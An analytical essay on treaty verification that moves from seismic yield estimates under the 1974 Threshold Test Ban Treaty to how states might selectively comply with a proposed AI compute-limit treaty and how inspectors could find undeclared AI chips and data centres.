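The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union observed it from 1976, although neither had ratified it. Explosions that large were easy to detect but hard to measure precisely enough to tell a legal test from an illegal one.

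In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe how American seismologists estimated the yield of nuclear tests. They measured the first waves to arrive, called P waves, at many stations abroad and averaged the results into a magnitude. Then they converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past tests of known size. Officials considered the result accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

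With an error that large, the choice of when to accuse matters a great deal. The following figures compare a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons with an illegal one of 300:

| Accuracy of the measurement | Accuse if the estimate exceeds | Chance of accusing the legal test | Chance of catching the illegal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factor of 2** | 150 kilotons | 50 per cent | About 97 per cent |
| **Factor of 2** | 300 kilotons | About 2.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
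| **Factor of 1.3** | 195 kilotons | About 2.5 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

Only the more accurate measurement keeps both errors small. Seismologists could have improved their measurements by combining P waves with two other kinds of seismic wave, because the random errors of the three methods are independent. If each method is accurate to a factor of K, Z methods together are accurate to a factor of K^(1/√Z). Three methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, would together be accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

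Witnesses from the Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that if a government had planned a 300-kiloton test, there would have been less than one chance in 40 that it would appear legal, and the same chance that it would appear to exceed 600. A state therefore can't count on random error to hide a deliberate violation, especially one it has to repeat.

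### How geology produced the charges

The more serious error was systematic. The formula was based mainly on American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, weakens them much less, so an explosion there looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. American scientists had a clear warning in 1965, when the formula overestimated an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

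Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions in Nevada, where m is the magnitude:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2, which the formula converts to roughly 630 kilotons. Seismologists first subtract a constant from the magnitude to correct for the difference in geology. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in this constant has a large effect on the estimate. Subtracting 0.2 lowers it to about 355 kilotons, and subtracting 0.45 lowers it to about 173.

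American monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 a panel of scientists advising the monitors agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data indicated, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely because it produced higher yield estimates. In Evernden and Marsh's formula, a correction of 0.2 instead of 0.45 doubles the estimated yield.

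From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Critics also used the charge to argue against the treaty itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), for example, treated Soviet violations as fact.

Other evidence supported the larger correction. Evernden and Marsh compared two yield estimates for each of 33 Soviet tests, one from P waves and one from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and are little affected by the deep rock. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times higher than the Rayleigh-wave estimates. The two sets agreed best with a correction of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at the Soviet Union's Arctic site. A separate method using P-wave travel times also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

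Even with the full correction, the five largest tests were estimated at 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh did not think this proved cheating. A slightly larger correction would bring the tests within the limit, local rock might have affected the readings, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. A 1988 report to Congress found that all the Soviet tests were within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit. The evidence therefore does not support the charge of large violations, although it cannot rule out a few small ones.

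President Reagan had meanwhile called for measurements at the test site. In a method called CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it needs the host's cooperation before each test, so it could not detect a secret one.

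The United States and the Soviet Union tried on-site measurement together in 1988. At an American test in Nevada, the on-site method, CORRTEX, reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. American officials said the test had been below the limit. Both CORRTEX figures were within the method's stated error, so they were consistent with a legal test. For the Soviet test that September, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site result. They concluded that this confirmed earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

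It is harder to say whether the accusers knew they were wrong. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that they knew from the start. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban, and point out that the institutions judging whether such treaties were verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. The 1977 panel may simply have been too cautious, but caution is a weaker excuse for charges that continued for years after several reviews had found no technical basis for them. In 1990 the government softened its wording to say that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

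More seismometers outside the Soviet Union would have reduced the random error but not the error from geology. Correcting the geological error required recording Soviet explosions of known size and deriving a separate formula for each test site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Some American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data that would have improved those measurements did not arrive until June 1988.

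## What an AI safety agreement would ask, and where states might comply selectively

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so both sides could at least argue about whether a test had exceeded a specific number. As of December 2026, none of the main international agreements on AI sets a limit that an inspector could measure or provides for inspections. The best source for obligations that a state could clearly keep or break is a draft treaty from a research institute, which no government has adopted.

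### Existing agreements

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to meet again in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The November meeting was scheduled for the 27th, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place as planned.

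War on the Rocks (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they have no verification or enforcement. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. States can easily drop these measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind. But a measure can produce evidence even without inspections. If an AI incident in one country became public and its government had not used the channel, the other side would learn something about how far to rely on the channel.

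In November the two presidents also reached an understanding on military AI, which the public knows mainly from Bessent's description. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

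Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Under the looser reading, an army could automate nearly everything after one approval and still claim to comply. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice.

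The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty among these agreements. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private firms, each party must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". A state that takes the second, lighter option is not violating the convention, even though most advanced AI comes from private firms. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security. Parties report their actions to a conference of all the parties, which cannot send inspectors.

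In September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists four layers of controls and audits. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, objects that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt these measures. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to discuss standards. A company could ignore most of the document without breaking it, so outside auditors would have little to verify even if the companies let them in.

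### What a stricter treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much deeper treaty, which would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which thinks that such a superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country would be free to verify the other's compliance independently.

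The treaty's central rule is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run must be declared or is forbidden. The draft would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are low enough that companies could not repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, though neither was the most advanced model of its time.

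To make the limit enforceable, states would have to find and report their AI chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover much more than giant data centres. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, partly to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

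The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

The talks between Washington and Beijing suggest two milder obligations: testing models before release and reporting incidents. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would let companies train models of any size, so a state could probably accept them much sooner.

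### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Compute is only a stand-in for what the parties want to limit, which is the capability of the finished model. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C operations when the treaty begins, then after t years it needs

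C / 3ᵗ.

A model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train at the start, a hundred times the limit, would need about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after a little over four, when a state could train it legally. By then, a model that originally needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²², and its developer would no longer have to ask for approval.

The limit on unmonitored chips weakens in the same way. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, they could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually matter too,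 and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

The parties could agree in advance to lower the threshold every year, but the compute needed does not fall at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not count.

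This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. If the restriction slowed the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed to train a given model would take about eleven years instead of four. But the restriction creates an opportunity for selective compliance. Suppose one state stops its research and another secretly continues. After two years, each trains a model with exactly 10²⁴ operations in a monitored data centre. The second state's model is as capable as one that the first state would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Inspectors who counted the operations perfectly would find both runs legal. They would discover the violation only if they recognised the new method in the training code or learned of the research some other way.

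### Which obligations a state might drop

No state has been bound by obligations like these, so the table below is a judgement based on the theory and treaty record in earlier sections. "Observability" means what another government would probably notice with its own intelligence and ordinary inspections.

| Obligation | Gain from breaking it | Observability | Likely form of selective compliance |
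|---|---|---|---|
| **Declare chips** | High, because undeclared chips make other violations possible | Fairly high for large data centres, low for small stocks | A correct but incomplete declaration |
| **Stay under the compute threshold** | High, since a single run can produce a valuable model | Low without access to the chips | Legal runs at declared sites and a larger one elsewhere, or a dispute over what counts as one run |
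| **Permit monitoring** | Moderate, from protecting secrets, but high if the state is hiding something | High, because inspectors know when a host refuses them | Delays, narrow access, and exemptions for military sites |
| **Restrict research** | High, and it grows each year | Very low, since research needs few people and little equipment | A ban on paper while work continues in secret or under a permitted label |
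| **Test models** | Low to moderate, mainly from earlier release | Moderate for whether tests took place, low for their quality | Easy tests, or tests only of models that the public will use |
| **Report incidents** | Moderate, from avoiding embarrassment and hiding weaknesses | High if the harm crosses a border, low if it stays inside a laboratory | Reports only of incidents that others would discover anyway |

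If this is right, states would be most likely to break the research restriction. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model must also hide chips or deceive the monitors at a declared site, so other governments have more than one chance to notice. If they had a 20 per cent chance of detecting the hidden chips and an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting the run, they would have a 44 per cent chance of detecting at least one. Secret research on algorithms needs far fewer chips, and perhaps only a few small experiments below every threshold.

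The gains from prohibited research also last longer than those from an undeclared data centre. Other states can insist that a violator close the data centre, but its researchers will still know what they have learned, so deterring prohibited research takes a higher chance of detection. The gains from a trained model fall somewhere in between. A government could promise to delete the model, but a copy fits on ordinary storage devices, and nobody could be certain that none remained.

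Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That makes it practical to identify them. But a small community will not necessarily leak secrets, since even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme lasted sixteen years before its first important defector.

The obligation to permit monitoring is different because others can see at once when a state breaks it. A government that wants to hide a breach of another obligation may therefore admit inspectors to nearly every site and refuse them at a few, giving a reason that is hard to reject. Military data centres are the obvious candidates, since armies increasingly use AI for intelligence, planning and targeting. Exempting those sites would make a treaty easier to sign, but it would also give a potential violator a place to carry out a forbidden training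 run.

States would probably comply best with the testing and incident reporting requirements, partly because these are the least demanding, so their record on them would be a poor guide to their compliance with the rest of the treaty.

### What governments think they would gain

Predictions about compliance depend heavily on what leaders believe superintelligence would do. Scher and colleagues think it would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. A government that fully shared this belief would see nothing to gain from cheating and would need no penalty to deter it. Trump has described the stakes very differently. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his preferred term for AI. Hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter a government that sees a decisive prize and little danger.

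Many leaders may be somewhere between these positions. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and losing control at −1,000. Secret development is then worth 100(1 − q) − 1,000q, where q is the chance of losing control. It stops being worthwhile when q exceeds about 9 per cent. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, so with these invented values, a small difference of opinion about the risk would determine whether the treaty needed strong verification. Officials may also believe that their own project would be safer than a rival's.

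A government that fears superintelligence might still cheat a little, developing models up to a point it considered safe and stopping there. It would gain most of the economic and military benefits while avoiding most of the danger. Fear of superintelligence is therefore a better reason to expect states not to race all the way to it than to expect them to observe a limit set far below it.

### Whether China and the United States would comply

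Some American critics expect China to cheat. The R Street Institute, for example, argues that binding agreements mainly restrain the states that keep their word. War on the Rocks gives reasons for scepticism that apply to both the United States and China: cheating would be hard to detect, neither country wants to disclose what it can do, and neither knows how much military advantage it would be giving up. These conditions make a strict treaty unlikely, and they would make selective compliance attractive if one were signed.

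Those who think an agreement is possible can point to signs of Chinese interest. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. But such statements are easy to make, and none commits China to a limit. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that in mid-2025 neither China nor the United States was worried enough to agree to a halt.

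Statements by Chinese advisers suggest which obligations would be easier for China to accept. At a forum in Hong Kong, several opposed calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development comes first and restrictions should apply to systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation and thought safety standards and mandatory incident reports could work without holding back innovation. They spoke as experts, not for the government. But if the government agrees with them, China would have much less reason to break duties on testing and reporting than to break a cap on training.

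A government could also sign sincerely and then fail to control its own companies. This may still explain why Chinese factories used the banned gas CFC-11. AI adds a problem of jurisdiction, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad. The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' report on Bessent. If a company from one country trained an oversized model on chips in another, each government might say that the other should have reported it. A treaty would have to assign responsibility for both the chips and their user. Otherwise, a state could keep a perfect register of the chips on its own territory while its companies trained models abroad.

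The United States has its own reasons to comply selectively. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead over China at a year or more and added that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A cap on training would hurt the leader more, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Rivals could also learn more from inspections of American laboratories than the United States could learn from inspections of theirs. By this reasoning, the United States would be most tempted to limit access and claim exemptions, while China would be more tempted to hide chips and catch up. These incentives could change quickly if the American lead shrank or grew.

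A secret training run might be harder to hide in the United States than in China, because American companies have investors, competitors and employees who can talk to journalists. A classified government project would be less exposed. The Defense Department is also expanding its use of AI. Frudd reports that in September its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command does not contradict the promise to keep humans involved, but it would make the meaning of "involved" much more important.

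Private firms own most of the American chips that a treaty would cover, so the US government could not comply just by restraining its own agencies. It would need a law that bound the companies, and the White House Accord is not one. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he favoured "reasonable" rules but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit of 10²⁴ operations could easily destroy that much.

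### How companies kept earlier promises

There is some evidence on how American firms treat safety promises that nobody enforces. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent.

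The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment would matter a great deal to a treaty on training, because a state that stole the weights of a powerful model would not need to train one. But a company scored zero if it had published no evidence that met the scoring criteria, so it may still have protected its models. Firms have good reason to keep security measures secret, and a company that publishes a lot can score well without being especially safe.

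These scores are evidence about firms, not states. The commitments carried no penalty and the companies had accepted no inspections, so the study cannot show how the same firms would behave under a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments also disclose verifiable evidence of how they keep them. A government preparing to join a treaty could require the same disclosure from its own firms before any foreign inspector arrived. It would then have a better idea of whether it could comply with the treaty.

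## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so its inspectors would need to know where nearly all AI chips are. They can't learn this by visiting declared data centres, just as inspectors in Iraq did not discover its enrichment work by visiting the declared fuel at Tuwaitha. The treaty's inspectors could instead count chips from the factory onwards to find how many are missing from the declarations, or search for the buildings that house undeclared chips.

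### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Chip accounting starts with a country's supply: the output of its own factories plus imports, minus exports. Inspectors would take these figures from production logs, sales records and customs data. They would then subtract the chips they had counted at declared sites and the chips whose loss they had confirmed:

unplaced chips = chips supplied − chips declared and counted − chips confirmed lost.

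Suppose a country has received a million chips, declares 940,000 and reports that it scrapped 30,000. If inspectors count the declared chips and see the remains of the scrapped ones, 30,000 are still unaccounted for. These could be in a secret data centre or a forgotten warehouse, or they may never have existed because the supply record was wrong. Small errors matter because the calculation subtracts one large number from another. If the supply figure could be wrong by 5 per cent either way, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 80,000. If inspectors never see the scrapped chips, those are unaccounted for too.

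AI chips are unusually easy to count because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Memory sales could therefore provide a second count. They think that inspectors could track every new chip and that nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced ones today. These are engineering judgements, since no such tracking system exists. If they are right, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start of the treaty.

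Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect chip tracking to be more reliable than a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they might check a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, which would probably require better security than current chips have.

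### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this reasoning to the world's existing stock, which they put at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in the category for China and 3.36 million belong to other owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That estimate is Koopmanschap and Barten's own judgement, and they give no calculation for it. The other figures come from *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

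These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. In Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal only 46,554 H100-equivalents, while each of the newest chips equals more than two. The missing million could therefore be over three million A100s or fewer than half a million of the newest chips.

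No one outside the industry knows the total exactly. Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The A100 figure, for a single quarter of 2022, has a 90 per cent range of about 113,000 to 191,000. An error of 5 per cent in the total of 20.2 million would be about a million, as large as the remainder. Inspectors with access to factory logs should be able to count much more accurately.

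Researchers can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of the tracing consisted of assigning chips to these five companies, which publish accounts. Epoch AI's researchers have identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, though they looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm.

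The 3.36 million under "other" are not all missing, either. Epoch AI uses this category for everything not attributed to the main owners, including chips held by known companies such as Tesla. China's 1.12 million excludes smuggled chips, which must be counted elsewhere in the total.

### The AI Futures Project's 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records would lead to most of the others. The figure comes from the group's modelling, as nobody has tried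 such a search.

The missing 1.5 per cent of the 2025 stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, far below Koopmanschap and Barten's million. Both estimates may be roughly right, because Koopmanschap and Barten were describing what outsiders can trace from public information, while the AI Futures Project assumes that two governments open company records and admit each other's inspectors.

The group also modelled a government trying to hide chips. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the agreement and both sides acted competently, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Even a share that small could supply a very large secret project, since the commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.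 That would be over 7 per cent of the 2025 stock, so the figures imply a much larger stock by the time of the deal, of at least 107 million if 1.5 million is no more than 1.4 per cent of it.

The commenter objected that so much hidden compute might be enough to build superintelligence, and asked what would stop the project from rediscovering forbidden algorithms. A member of the team replied that the 1.5 million figure does not yet account for detection, presumably meaning the later discovery of hidden compute. He added that algorithms may spread to a secret project but chips do not, which is why Plan A holds algorithms back while letting the legal stock of chips grow, so that the hidden share would fall every year.

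Alexander reports the group's calculation that a state with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The calculation seems to depend heavily on slow algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 1.5 per cent of today's chips would need less than four years to match what the whole stock can do now. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would need a little over ten years.

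Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they still report "substantial uncertainty". According to Timewell (2026), they were revising their supporting papers as late as 23 September, so the July figures may since have changed.

### What smuggling estimates show

American export controls provide some evidence of how many chips escape notice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

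Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The researchers reduced this number to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much smuggling went undetected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. If they made up a tenth, it would be 1.5 million, and if they made up 80 per cent, it would be less than 190,000.

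Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate's range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

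Earlier estimates were lower, but their intervals overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. There is little evidence from inside China. CNAS (2025) cites one start-up founder's estimate that the country had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024.

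The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows chip accounting on a small scale. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the unaccounted-for processors went to China.

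Records can also reveal purchases too small for a satellite to notice. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found from Chinese procurement documents that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments. But they use trackers only for shipments already under investigation, so the trackers reveal little about smuggling they don't suspect.

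These uncertainties would make a Chinese declaration hard to judge. Adding the smuggling estimate to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that China obtained by other routes gives a total between about 1.4 million and 2.7 million. If China declared 1.5 million, it might be telling the truth or hiding more than a million. An American government could falsely accuse China if it treated the median of about 1.8 million as the true figure. To narrow the range, it would need China's own purchase records or a physical search.

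### Looking for the buildings

Large data centres are easy to see from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two of them. At a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images showed that this claim was premature, without anyone visiting the site. An image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

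The second site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the AI company xAI. The analyst identified the main hall, electrical substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment. One substation looked about the same size as another with a known capacity of 150 megawatts, and the local utility's plans confirmed that it would supply roughly that amount. A calculation based on the visible cooling equipment put the whole site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, when the permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

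These results were measured only on sites that the analyst already knew about. The study covers only data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. According to the study, ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because a finished hall can look like any other large building. Photographs also cannot show the chips inside. They are most useful during construction, when each stage, from clearing the ground to installing cooling equipment, visibly changes the site. A smaller data centre in an existing building may never go through those stages.

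Thermal imaging is a possible alternative. A data centre's walls, roof and chillers give off heat, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images that show details as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists suggests trying such images on working data centres but did not test them.

Automatic searching has had one small test. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence that it cannot find small sites, since a method that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. In a national search of a million buildings, even a false alarm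 rate of one in a thousand would leave inspectors with about a thousand buildings to rule out that are not data centres.

Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also have steady demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Getting electricity records also usually requires the cooperation of the host's utilities, unlike getting satellite images.

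### Why small sites are hard to find

A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 5 to 7 megawatts, less than any data centre that Clymer's classifier reliably recognised. Each chip has a rated power of 700 watts, so the chips alone use 3.5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, which gives 7 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one megawatt per thousand H100s gives 5.

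Larger sites are easier to detect mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chillers or cooling towers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is an unusual combination. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

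There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is also typical of medium-sized businesses, of which there are millions.

Small sites matter because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips, and no single site would be conspicuous. However, others would need to find only one site to expose the project. If each site had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one of the twenty would be 88 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent.

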